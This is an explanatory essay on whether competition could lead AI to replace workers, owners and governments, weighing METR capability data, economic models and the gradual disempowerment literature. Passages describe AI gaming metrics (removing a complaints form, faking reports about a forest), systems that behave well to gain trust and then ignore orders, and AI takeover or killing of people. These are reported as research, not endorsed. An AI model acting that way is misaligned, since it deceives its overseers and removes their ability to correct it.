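# Whether AI could gradually replace humans, and the economic incentives that would drive or slow it

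## What it would mean for AI to replace people

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to write software, answer customers and draft documents, work that they would otherwise pay people to do. If machines could do every job more cheaply than people, a firm that wanted to stay in business would have a reason to replace its workers and then its managers. The same reasoning seems to apply to the firm's owners and to the officials who govern the country. What, if anything, would stop firms and governments from replacing everyone?

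CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* illustrates the question with an imaginary hammer maker. Its chief executive has known the staff for years and does not want to dismiss them. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster, and software that runs the office, for much less than the staff cost. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so the chief executive has to do the same or close the company. The article describes the same pressure in war, where an army that relies on people to make decisions would be slower than an enemy that lets machines make them.

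The story assumes that the robots never make mistakes, that they cost far less than people, and that buyers do not care who made the hammer. If any of these assumptions is false, the company may keep some or all of its staff. Much of the dispute over replacement is about how far such assumptions will hold, in which parts of the economy, and when.

### Three outcomes

Replacement could have any of three outcomes: employers and governments stop needing people's work, people lose control of the economy and the state, or people die out. Each step from one outcome to the next needs its own argument, which discussions often omit.

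People can lose work without losing influence. Pensioners vote, and shareholders collect dividends from firms where they have never worked. The argument that lost work leads to lost control also assumes that governments and markets serve people largely because they depend on people's labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes that claim, and its title has become the name for a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines take over human roles, without a seizure of power. Kulveit told CBS News that oil states offer a preview, saying they tend to be authoritarian because they do not rely on most of their citizens for taxes. The comparison is only suggestive. Norway has both oil and a democracy, and even an authoritarian oil state needs human soldiers and police, so no existing country shows how a government behaves when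 it no longer needs people.

People can also lose control while keeping their jobs and their formal power to decide. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile of the problem by a careers-advice organisation, imagines a corporate board that overrules its AI systems' advice, after which the share price collapses because the AI systems had the better strategy. It also imagines officials who no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them.

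Losing control to AI would not have to be fatal, or even unpleasant. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people living happily in a society run by benevolent AI systems. For extinction to follow, whatever runs the economy would have to permanently stop supplying people everywhere with food, land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this is possible because human flourishing takes a substantial amount of the world's resources, but they say only that extinction "could plausibly" result. An AI system that pursued power for itself might also kill people more directly, while they still had jobs and votes.

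### Terms

A task is one piece of work, such as fitting a handle to a hammer head. A job is the bundle of tasks that one person does. A worker who fits handles may also inspect the wood, train new staff and notice when a machine sounds wrong. If a robot takes over fitting the handles, the worker may still have a job, though a different one.

Economists call a machine a substitute for a person's work if it lowers the demand for that work, and a complement if it raises that demand. If a robot in a hammer factory lets one fitter do the work of five, and the factory sells the same number of hammers, the robot is a substitute for fitters. If the robot makes hammers so much cheaper that the factory sells far more of them and needs extra lorry drivers, it is a complement to drivers. Knowing what a machine can do is therefore not enough to predict whether it will put a given person out of work.

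The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people as pay for work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings, land and companies. If a country earns $100 billion a year and $60 billion of that is pay for work, its labour share is 60%. If machines then double the country's income while everyone's pay stays the same, the labour share drops to 30%. A falling labour share can therefore mean that workers are getting poorer, or only that owners' incomes are growing faster than workers' pay.

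Full automation means that machines can do every task at least as well as people and more cheaply. The hammer factory falls short if even one task remains that no robot can do, or that a robot does at twice an electrician's price, such as crawling behind a furnace to mend a cable. The term refers only to what machines can do and at what cost, so a country could reach full automation and still require by law that judges be human.

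An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of actions, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. If a factory needed steel, a chatbot might explain how to compare suppliers, while an agent would check the factory's stock, compare prices, place the order and query the invoice if it was wrong. Agents matter to whether AI could replace people because a job consists mostly of actions like these, which depend on one another.

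A misaligned AI behaves in ways the people it serves don't want. If a factory tells an agent to reduce complaints, for example, the agent might remove the complaints form from the website, which would lower the number of complaints without making customers any happier. The most discussed worry about misalignment is far more serious and concerns systems that deceive their makers and seek power. 80,000 Hours distinguishes this from gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if engineers prevented such scheming, because companies and governments would, for their own advantage, hand control to systems that followed instructions.

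Disempowerment comes in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but lose influence. For example, a town might live comfortably on payments from an automated mine but have no say over where the mine digs or what happens to the river. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure basic needs. This would happen to the town if the payments stopped and the mine's owners outbid the residents for water and land, while the residents had nothing to sell that anyone wanted. People may use the same word for both conditions but want quite different remedies, depending on which one they fear.

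### How capable AI agents are in late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its time horizon is the length of task, counted in the time a human expert would need, that an agent completes with a given probability. It does not mean the length of time for which an agent can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most of them pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can. It runs an agent six times on each task, and then fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

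chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, T is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon lies where (t/T)^b equals one quarter. If b is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of only two.

An employer who gives an agent ten tasks at the length of its 50% horizon can expect it to fail about five, and somebody has to find out which. At the 80% horizon, it will fail about two. The agent is more likely to fail some tasks than others, however. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks belonged to which group could get more out of the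 agent than its average success rate suggests.

Horizons have grown quickly. In January METR (2026) estimated the horizon at 50% success as about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so the January figures are no longer exact. That same month Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the estimate for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. She added in the same piece, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that she did not take the number literally. In May METR added Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with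 its current tasks. At 80% success the model's horizon is only about four hours, according to a rough reading of the chart by the commentator Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

The top of the scale is hard to measure because few long tasks have known human times. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured how long people took on only five of them; the other times are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore more reliable than any single figure in hours, though it too could change if METR had given its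 harder tasks to stronger people, which the reanalysis could not test.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some of the early growth in horizons took little improvement in ability.

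On 20 November, METR updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers abilities relevant to AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgement than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the results useful.

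That weakness matters for replacement because most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR gives this as one reason an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Another is that its tasks come mostly from software and closely related fields. METR also bases its human completion times on capable newcomers, such as freelance contractors. An employee who already knows the project would often be faster.

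Agents succeed less often on work inside AI companies than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that agents working alone succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate also varied with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure would be lower without his adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools.

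Some of that gap arises because METR's times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert may need as little as a tenth of the time they take. Naam grants this, but argues that it cannot explain why the horizons forecasters extrapolate from benchmarks are 33 times his figure for OpenAI and 41 times his figure for Google. His numbers are a good reason not to treat METR's hours as hours of ordinary office work, but a weaker reason to expect slow progress, because success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% between March and October. There is little outside evidence on the pace. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), METR also reported in November that development at Anthropic was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly with the help of AI, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

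### The points in dispute

Critics dispute the argument that competition will lead to AI replacing everyone in three ways. Some think people will keep paid work even if machines are better at it. Others accept that paid work may disappear but expect people to stay in charge as owners, customers and voters. Still others think poor machine performance and slow progress in robotics leave decades to respond. Who is right depends largely on when replacing a worker saves money, how suddenly replacement would spread, when robots could do physical work, and whether executives and governments would ever give up their own positions.

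## The argument that competition replaces workers, then owners, then governments

The chief executive of CBS News's imaginary hammer company would rather keep her staff, but competition means that makes little difference. To use invented prices, each hammer costs her $9 to make, including $5 in pay, and sells for $10. Her rival's robots and software do the same work for $1 a hammer, so the rival's total cost is $5 and it can sell at $7. If she matches that price, she loses $2 on every hammer. If she keeps charging $10, she needs customers who will pay $3 extra for a hammer made by people. Savings or a patient lender would let her delay, but sooner or later she has to dismiss the staff or close.

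The argument from competition doesn't depend on employers wanting to get rid of workers, because the pressure falls on kind employers too. Some people think owners do want this. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero'*, reports the view of Daniel Miessler, a security specialist, that companies have never liked paying people and would employ none if they could. Miessler estimates that the world's knowledge workers are paid about $50 trillion a year, all of which he thinks companies would like to save. The argument doesn't depend on this figure either, which is probably too high, since the whole world produces roughly $120 trillion a year and only a little over half of that is pay for work of any kind.

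The pressure also begins before AI can do a whole job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI agents alone. In the hammer trade, a rival might keep one of its four purchasing clerks and have that clerk use AI to do the work of all four. The other three would lose their jobs to a colleague using AI, and people in the town would see this as ordinary efficiency.

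### The argument in seven premises

One factory's troubles do not show that people everywhere will lose their work, still less that they will lose control of the state. To get that far, the argument needs six premises:

1. AI's abilities: machines become able to do every task, mental or physical, at least as well as people and more cheaply.
2. Economic: firms that keep people on such tasks lose customers and investors to firms that do not, because few buyers pay extra for human work.
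3. Economic: the same pressure reaches managers, executives and investors, since deciding what to make and where to put money is also a task.
4. Political: governments and markets serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and military service, and votes and shares would not be enough without that need.
5. Political: governments in conflict gain an advantage by letting machines decide, so those that keep people in charge fall behind.
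6. Political: no group of voters, firms or states stops the process while it still can.

If all six are true, people lose their work and then their control. The conclusion that people die out takes one more:

7. Economic and political: whatever runs the economy permanently takes or neglects the things people need to live, everywhere, and nobody can prevent it.

The premises can all hold even if nobody wants the outcome. The argument also matters if the first premise is only approximately true. If machines did 95% of the work, a government could still raise most of its revenue without most of its citizens.

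### Why firms would prefer machines

In a paper on gradual disempowerment, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, Kulveit and colleagues give four incentives for replacing people with AI. The first is competition, which pushes companies to cut human oversight as well as human labour. If the hammer company's chief executive insists on approving every order that an AI agent wants to place, a competitor who lets the agent place its own orders gets the cheap steel before she has read the message.

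Another incentive is that AI is easy to copy. Every good toolmaker takes years to train, but once a company has an AI system that can do a job, it can run a thousand copies for the price of the computing power. Ben Shiller, an economist at Brandeis University, told Lichtenberg that a firm that had an idea at midnight could add such workers right then, and that they are so cheap that slightly worse work would not matter. Whether it matters depends on how much harm a mistake can do, which is greater for a loose hammer head than for a clumsy advertisement. Robots are also harder to copy than software, because someone has to build each one.

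The third incentive comes from the law. Employers have to follow rules on minimum pay, working hours and safety, and in most countries they also pay social insurance contributions. Few such rules apply to AI agents. If a clerk and an equally productive AI system each cost $40,000 a year before tax, a 20% charge on wages makes the clerk $8,000 more expensive. A parliament could close this gap, but it could not remove the advantage AI has from being easier to copy than people.

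The fourth takes effect before AI can do the work well. If students expect AI to do accounting within five years, fewer of them will study it, and firms and governments will cut their spending on training for the same reason. Five years later there are fewer skilled accountants, and even a mediocre AI system can outperform those who remain, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling. However, a shortage of accountants raises their pay, which should attract students again if they believe the higher pay will last.

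Skills can also fade after a machine takes over. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people lose skills they stop practising, and that there may then be nobody who can fix the system when it fails. A hammer company that wanted to go back to human workers might find no one in town who could fit a handle.

### How the economy, culture and the state weaken one another's checks

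Kulveit and colleagues get from lost jobs to lost control in six claims:

- Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
- Two things keep them doing so: deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the fact that none of these systems can run without human labour and thought.
- As machines take over the labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
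- Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
- Because the systems depend on one another, trouble in one makes the others worse.
- If they all drift away from what people want, people will probably end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument rests on the claim that dependence on human labour protects people. A government that cares nothing for its citizens still has a reason to keep them healthy and educated if it relies on taxes from their work. It also has to worry about strikes and about whether soldiers would fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this protection because they have never lived without it. Losing their jobs would also weaken people's deliberate influence, since a person with no income can't choose what to buy.

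A single firm can have an incentive to harm its customers. For example, a lender that earns more from customers who misunderstand their contracts has a reason to confuse them. Its staff may be bad at this or ashamed of it, but an AI system told to raise profits could test thousands of wordings and keep the most confusing one.

The hammer town illustrates how weakening one check weakens the others. After the company dismisses its staff, the town council considers a tax on robots to support them. A generation earlier, the workers paid much of the local tax and could strike, but now the company pays most of it and can threaten to leave. The company can also pay for advertising and AI-written news praising cheap hammers, and residents get much of their advice from AI systems too. If the council drops the tax, the company has more money to spend on its next campaign.

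Writers who accept this argument disagree about where the trouble would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it would start in culture, because culture is where people form the values that guide how they vote and what they regulate. As proof, the paper claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but it cites a work from 2014, which is too early to establish this.

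*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) focuses on public money. It makes the comparison with oil states and urges governments to start taxing AI use while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. The comparison supports less than the paper claims. The paper says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both governments have spent oil money on public jobs and health care for citizens while giving them little say in how they are governed, which is closer to relative disempowerment than to absolute.

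In a 2025 interview that Wiblin published, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, stressed that the AI systems can be obedient throughout. For example, the agent that writes the hammer company's news does exactly what the company wants.

### Workers, owners and officials

Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual change in several areas at once, while Borretti (2026), in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, describes change that happens in stages. He argues against people who expect AI to end most paid work and hope to save themselves by getting rich first, for example by earning shares in an AI company. He starts from full automation, which he admits he can't prove will happen, and thinks everything else follows if it does.

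In his account, workers are replaced first. By 2036 or earlier, businesses have replaced most of their staff with AI to raise profits. A few people keep jobs in which customers want to deal with a human, and some doctors stay on to take the blame when an AI system makes a mistake.

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked Lichtenberg who would buy the products if nobody earned a wage, and complained that technology executives think about supply and forget demand. Borretti answers that the government would tax the machine economy and pay the unemployed, who would spend the money on food and rent. The government would also buy goods such as missiles, and that money would pass down to smelters and mines that AI systems run. This meets the objection, but it leaves most people dependent on the state for their income.

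Owners are next. By this stage, society consists of machines that do the work, a state that controls the use of force, and a few shareholders who contribute to neither. They have their shares only because the state enforces property rights. In a war for survival, Borretti argues, the state would demand their factories, and if they sued, it would arrest them and take the shares. A government that did this today would scare away the people who run and finance companies, but AI systems would keep working. In his example, the AI chief executive of the arms maker Raytheon finds that generals and members of Congress have replaced the board, and goes back to building missiles. Rich people may be less defenceless than this, but he is right that they depend on others to enforce their ownership.

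Government officials are the last to be replaced. They sleep, know a fraction of what the AI systems know, and slow down every decision that waits for them. If an attack comes at night, a state whose AI system can respond immediately has an advantage over one that has to wake its president. Governments therefore hand over more and more decisions, until leaders merely pick from a list of options written by an AI system. Borretti considers the objection that democracies have historically done better than dictatorships. He thinks we can learn little from that record because all the rivals were human, and suggests that a democracy of apes would still lose to a dictatorship of humans.

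The last two stages both depend on war or the threat of it. In a long peace, the state has less reason to seize factories, and it matters less if the president is asleep when a decision is needed. The argument for replacing owners also weakens the argument for replacing governments. Owners become dispensable because the AI systems obey whoever holds the shares, but systems that obedient would also let officials take back decisions when the war ended. Borretti's argument therefore needs either a conflict that never ends or AI systems that stop obeying. Near the end of the essay, he does argue that a mind far beyond ours would resent serving us, but that claim is about the nature of AI and doesn't depend on competition.

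He also concedes that an economy in which people keep some productive roles might outperform one of machines alone, because of comparative advantage, and he asks anyone who can show this rigorously to do so. His own argument ends with people still alive, and he compares them to mice in the walls of a factory and to pets.

### Earlier versions of the argument

Ten years before Borretti, *Ascended Economy?* (Alexander, 2016) described an economy in which even the customers are no longer human. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor with a design algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software, and each change raises profits. Then an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which now makes batteries only for the trucks that carry raw materials between other companies of the same kind. The economy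 keeps building mines, roads and factories that don't serve any people.

The smallest such economy would have two firms, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses those robots to produce steel. Each buys from the other and grows, whether or not any person wants steel.

Alexander then explains why he doubts this would happen. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones sold to those companies, so every chain of orders should end with a human customer. Nobody has a reason to finance a closed loop. One might form by accident, much as two pricing programs once bid a book about fly genetics up to more than $20 million. Long chains might also drift slightly from what customers want at each link. As an invented example, if every firm delivered 99% of what its customer wanted, a chain of a hundred firms would deliver 37%. Ultimately, he does not expect this future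 because he thinks a superintelligent AI would probably emerge from a laboratory before anyone had time to build an economy around it.

His reasoning about customers is a real problem for the view that a machine economy would stop serving people. As long as people hold the money and the shares, companies have to please at least a few of them.

Another version, circulated on internet forums, focuses on investors. A company automates customer service, then sales and marketing, and then the engineers who built the automation. Its venture capitalists realize they no longer need the executives, and soon let software choose which companies to start. Readers have objected that many ordinary people own shares through their pensions, and that a government could tax the profits and buy shares for everybody else. Even if the government did neither, the investors would still own everything, so the story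 describes extreme inequality with a few people firmly in charge.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) explains how owners could keep their shares but lose control if engineers fail to make AI systems try to do what their operators intend. Such systems would be best at goals that someone can measure quickly. They would reduce reported crime more easily than actual crime, and increase wealth on paper more easily than real control over resources. An investor who spends her profits on saving a forest might receive convincing reports about it even though the forest no longer exists.

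People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures. But as the economy became harder to understand, they would need AI systems to do the checking too, and those systems would have measurable goals of their own. Some states might slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily. The second half of his essay is about systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well while that earns them trust and stop once society is too dependent on them to recover, so a general might give an order and find that the machines ignore it.

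These accounts call for different remedies. In Christiano's, owners lose control because AI systems don't do what the owners want, so better engineering would help. It wouldn't help the shareholders in Borretti's account, because their machines obey the state that took their property. Nor would it help the citizens in Kulveit and colleagues' account, because their institutions have obedient AI systems and no longer need them.

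### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues consider human extinction possible through competition for land, energy and supplies. For example, a hectare might grow $1,000 worth of food a year, while an AI-run company could earn $5,000 by covering it with solar panels for a data centre. The company would outbid the farmer unless hungry people could pay more for the food, and people without income could not. Supplies of insulin or fertiliser could fail less noticeably, without any ban, if factories switched to customers with more money.

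This competition could kill a great many people without killing everyone. A farmer who owns her land and eats what she grows doesn't have to outbid anyone. To remove her, someone has to seize the land, tax it in money she can't earn, or poison it. Wealthy people could keep land for themselves as long as they had any influence. For everyone to die, the machines would also have to be self-sufficient, or the collapse of human society would shut down their factories. This would have to happen everywhere people live, with no government able or willing to set aside enough land for its people.

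Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people live in many places and circumstances, and that some could adapt even after a global disaster. An argument that AI would cause extinction therefore has to show why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail. Permanent disempowerment, which they trace separately, doesn't require anyone to die. Authority passes to AI systems, people lose real influence, and then they lose every realistic way of getting it back.

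The writers most confident about extinction tend to add a premise. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch (2024) expects automated industries to grow until they can sustain an economy without people, who would then die from pollution, depleted resources, war or all three. He gives a probability of 44% for this process between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the decade after that. Kulveit and colleagues quote this personal estimate as 40%. Critch expects extinction because he thinks a growing and powerful share of people would accept it. They might, but this premise does not follow from competition between firms. His remedy is to strengthen industries such as health care, which have a commercial interest in keeping people alive.

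A commenter on Critch's post doubts that automated industry would be what killed people, because AI advanced enough to replace all of industry could also produce much faster ways to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose. If people had solved the problem of controlling AI, the commenter does not see why factories alone would kill them. Mowshowitz (2025) is more pessimistic in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive long after handing over power, even to AI systems that had followed their users' wishes.

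In *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction*, A. Nobody argues that competition prevents any company or government from slowing down. He then adds a different premise, that the AI kills people because it wants to survive and regards them as a threat. Competition explains only why no one stopped the AI in time, and the killing is an ordinary takeover by a misaligned AI. He also allows that the AI might control people instead of eliminating them, so his argument does not establish that humans would go extinct.

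### Premises an opponent can deny

The argument that people lose control fails if any one of the first six premises is false. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The premises are not independent, since more capable AI makes several of them more likely together, so the real figure would be higher. A premise can also be partly true. If robots remained too expensive for half of all physical work, for example, the process would slow but might otherwise stay the same.

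The premise about AI's abilities is a forecast, and the best measurements so far come mostly from software. Even someone who accepts that machines will be better at everything can still expect people to earn wages, because of comparative advantage or because customers want some services from a person.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, offers a simpler reason to deny the political premises. It accepts that such corporations might come to control much of the economy, but argues that people could tax them and share out the money. These taxes might do less economic damage than taxes on people, since an AI system may have no desire for leisure. People would also keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would agree that people might keep the vote, but they doubt the law paper's assumption that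 a government that didn't need its voters would go on respecting the result.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) disputes the premise that nobody stops the process. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that the society they describe moves towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight over it, possibly long before AI can do everything. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

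The complaint is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do expect resistance, and much of their paper is about why it would weaken as companies gained influence over politics and culture. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their fourth incentive depends on the kind of self-fulfilling belief that Jedlička accuses them of leaving out. Jedlička's point about timing is stronger. Workers who can still strike and voters whose taxes the state still needs have the most power at the start, and the argument doesn't show that they would wait until they had lost it. Roland's image of a door is less helpful, because a firm or an army that stays outside may lose to one that goes in, so people would have to refuse together. More conflict wouldn't necessarily help them either, since war drives Borretti's last two stages.

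Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone would lose. He finds the argument most convincing when AI systems are misaligned or a small group ends up with the power. If AI systems obey, somebody is giving the orders, and that person has a strong incentive to keep doing so. For most people, the result might be no better than rule by machines. But preventing it would mean stopping a few people from gaining control of the AI systems, which is a more familiar political problem than a society in which nobody is in charge.

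## The argument that people keep paid work

Many economists doubt the assumption behind the argument from competition, that a firm has no reason to hire a person once a machine does the same work better and more cheaply. They give three reasons. Computing power may be too scarce to use on everything machines can do, which would leave people the tasks where machines have the smallest lead. Some tasks that people do may be bottlenecks for all the others, making the people who do them more valuable as machines improve. And some buyers want a human to do the work. Each reason must also explain why the jobs left to people would pay enough to live on.

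### Comparative advantage while computing power is scarce

Suppose that in one hour a machine can write 100 pages or handle 20 customer calls, while a person can write two pages or handle four calls. The machine is faster at both, but each call it handles means five fewer pages written, while each call the person handles means only half a page less. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in calls, meaning that less other output is lost when she takes one.

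Suppose a worker handles four phone calls in an hour, which would take a machine 0.2 hours. The machine can use that time to write 20 pages. If she spent the hour writing instead, she would save only 0.02 machine-hours. A firm that has more work than its machines can do should therefore hire her to answer the phone.

The firm will pay her at most what the freed machine time is worth. If a machine-hour costs $50, the 0.2 machine-hours freed by an hour of her work are worth $10, so her wage can reach $10 an hour. If a machine-hour costs $1, her wage can reach only 20 cents an hour. Comparative advantage creates room for a trade in both cases, but it doesn't guarantee her a living wage. In the second case, the firm won't hire her at all if training her and checking her work cost more than 20 cents an hour, or if the law sets a minimum wage above that.

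In this argument, a worker's pay depends on the price of a machine-hour. Serôdio argues in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs* that the limit on replacing people would be the opportunity cost of computing power, or what it could earn in its best alternative use. A machine-hour that uses $1 of electricity still rents for $50 if another firm can earn $50 with it. However, a gap that large would give chip makers a strong reason to build more machines, which would lower the price.

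*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models an economy that has far more computing power than human time, but always has another problem worth trying. All work consists of solving problems. Each person can solve some of them alone, an AI system can solve a fixed share, and anyone who gets stuck can ask a manager, who may be a human or the AI system. In this model, computing power rents for what the AI system could earn by working alone, and everyone stays employed, including people who know less than the AI system does.

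To put invented numbers into their equations, suppose that a solved problem is worth $100, that the AI system can solve 60% of problems and a worker 40%, and that each tries one a day. A day of computing power then rents for $60. Alone, the worker earns an average of $40 a day. If she asks the AI system for help whenever she fails, and each request takes half a day of computing power, her average output rises to $60 a day and the help costs $18. A firm can then pay her $42, which is $2 more than she earns alone, even though the AI system knows more than she does.

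This result depends on there always being another valuable use for computing power. Ide and Talamàs also consider the case in which those uses run out. The price of computing power then falls to zero and routine human jobs disappear. Only people who know more than the AI system still have work, and they handle the problems it can't solve.

Computing power for the most advanced AI models still looks scarce. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, a page that collects the research institute's estimates, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on these models. Even if 171 million agents worked day and night, they would work only about a fifth as many hours as the world's roughly 3.6 billion workers. But the same chips could run billions of agents on efficient open models, which might be good enough for tasks such as answering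 a phone.

Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. If the cost of handling a call fell at that rate, the phone worker's highest possible wage would drop from $10 to 77 cents after one year and to six cents after two. The cost of calls may not fall at the same rate as the benchmark costs, but the worker's wage is not secure if it depends on machines staying expensive.

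### Why comparative advantage sets no minimum wage

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett objects that comparative advantage is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as technology that can replace human workers in every task.

When people do all the work, wages can't stay below subsistence, the least a person can live on. If they fell that low, workers would die, and employers would have to pay more to attract the survivors. Machines that can replace any worker remove this floor. The lowest possible wage is then the cost of running the machine, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two in three chance by 2125. He didn't derive these figures from a model,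 and he says they allow for the possibility that regulation or a preference for human workers will keep wages up.

Optimists can point to two centuries in which average wages rose while machines took over task after task. In his talk *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek replied that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He argued that it created them in the past because production could not grow without people.

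Economists have compared workers to horses at least since Wassily Leontief did so in the 1980s. Railways complemented horses for decades, because they brought more goods to stations and horses had to pull those goods the rest of the way. Lorries and tractors were substitutes, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about three million by 1960. Horses in 1960 still had a comparative advantage in something, but most horses' work was worth less than their feed and stabling, so farmers stopped breeding them.

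Unlike horses, people can learn new kinds of work, which is how they stayed employed after earlier machines arrived. Under full automation this ability would no longer be enough, because machines could do the new work too. People can also own land and shares, and vote, but those are ways to live without a wage.

### Bottleneck tasks

A task is a bottleneck if total output can't grow until more of that task is done, no matter how much of everything else is available. Suppose an insurance claim takes nine hours of paperwork and a one-hour visit to the damaged house. An employee can settle four claims in a 40-hour week. If AI takes over the paperwork, she can settle 40, and only her visits limit the number. As long as the insurer has enough claims to settle, her time becomes more valuable, because each hour now settles one claim instead of a tenth of one. The example assumes that robots can't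 make the visits.

Improving the machines can also make careful human work more valuable. Suppose a product goes through ten steps, and a mistake at any of them ruins it. If nine of the steps each succeed 90% of the time, only 39% of the products get through those nine intact. A person at the tenth step who raises her success rate from 90% to 99% then saves three or four more products in every hundred. If machines make the other nine steps perfect, the same improvement saves nine more.

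Serôdio adds that separating the tasks in a job can be expensive. A radiologist who reads scans also talks to patients and trains colleagues, and a hospital that gave the scans to an AI system would have to coordinate the system with whoever did the rest. He thinks firms also employ people because no contract can cover everything that might come up, and because workers know things about their own effort and judgement that an employer can't see. But this last point may favour machines, because a firm can read an AI agent's records and test a thousand copies before relying on one, which it can't do with a job applicant. Serôdio accepts that firms will automate whole jobs once AI does all the tasks in them more cheaply, but he thinks this could take a long time or never happen.

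Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, calculate what bottlenecks would do to wages. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by the computing power a machine would need. Machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. The tasks are complements, so plenty of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. Workers are scarce, and earn more than machines, as long as

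K/L > F/(1 − F)

where K is the amount of capital, such as machines and computers, L is the amount of labour, and F is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, workers remain scarce until machines can do ten-elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%.

In one example with that ratio, wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, because a highly productive economy still depends on human work. Then, starting at about 83%, well before full automation, wages fall by some 85%. Only people can do the remaining tasks, but all the workers have crowded into them, so an extra worker adds little.

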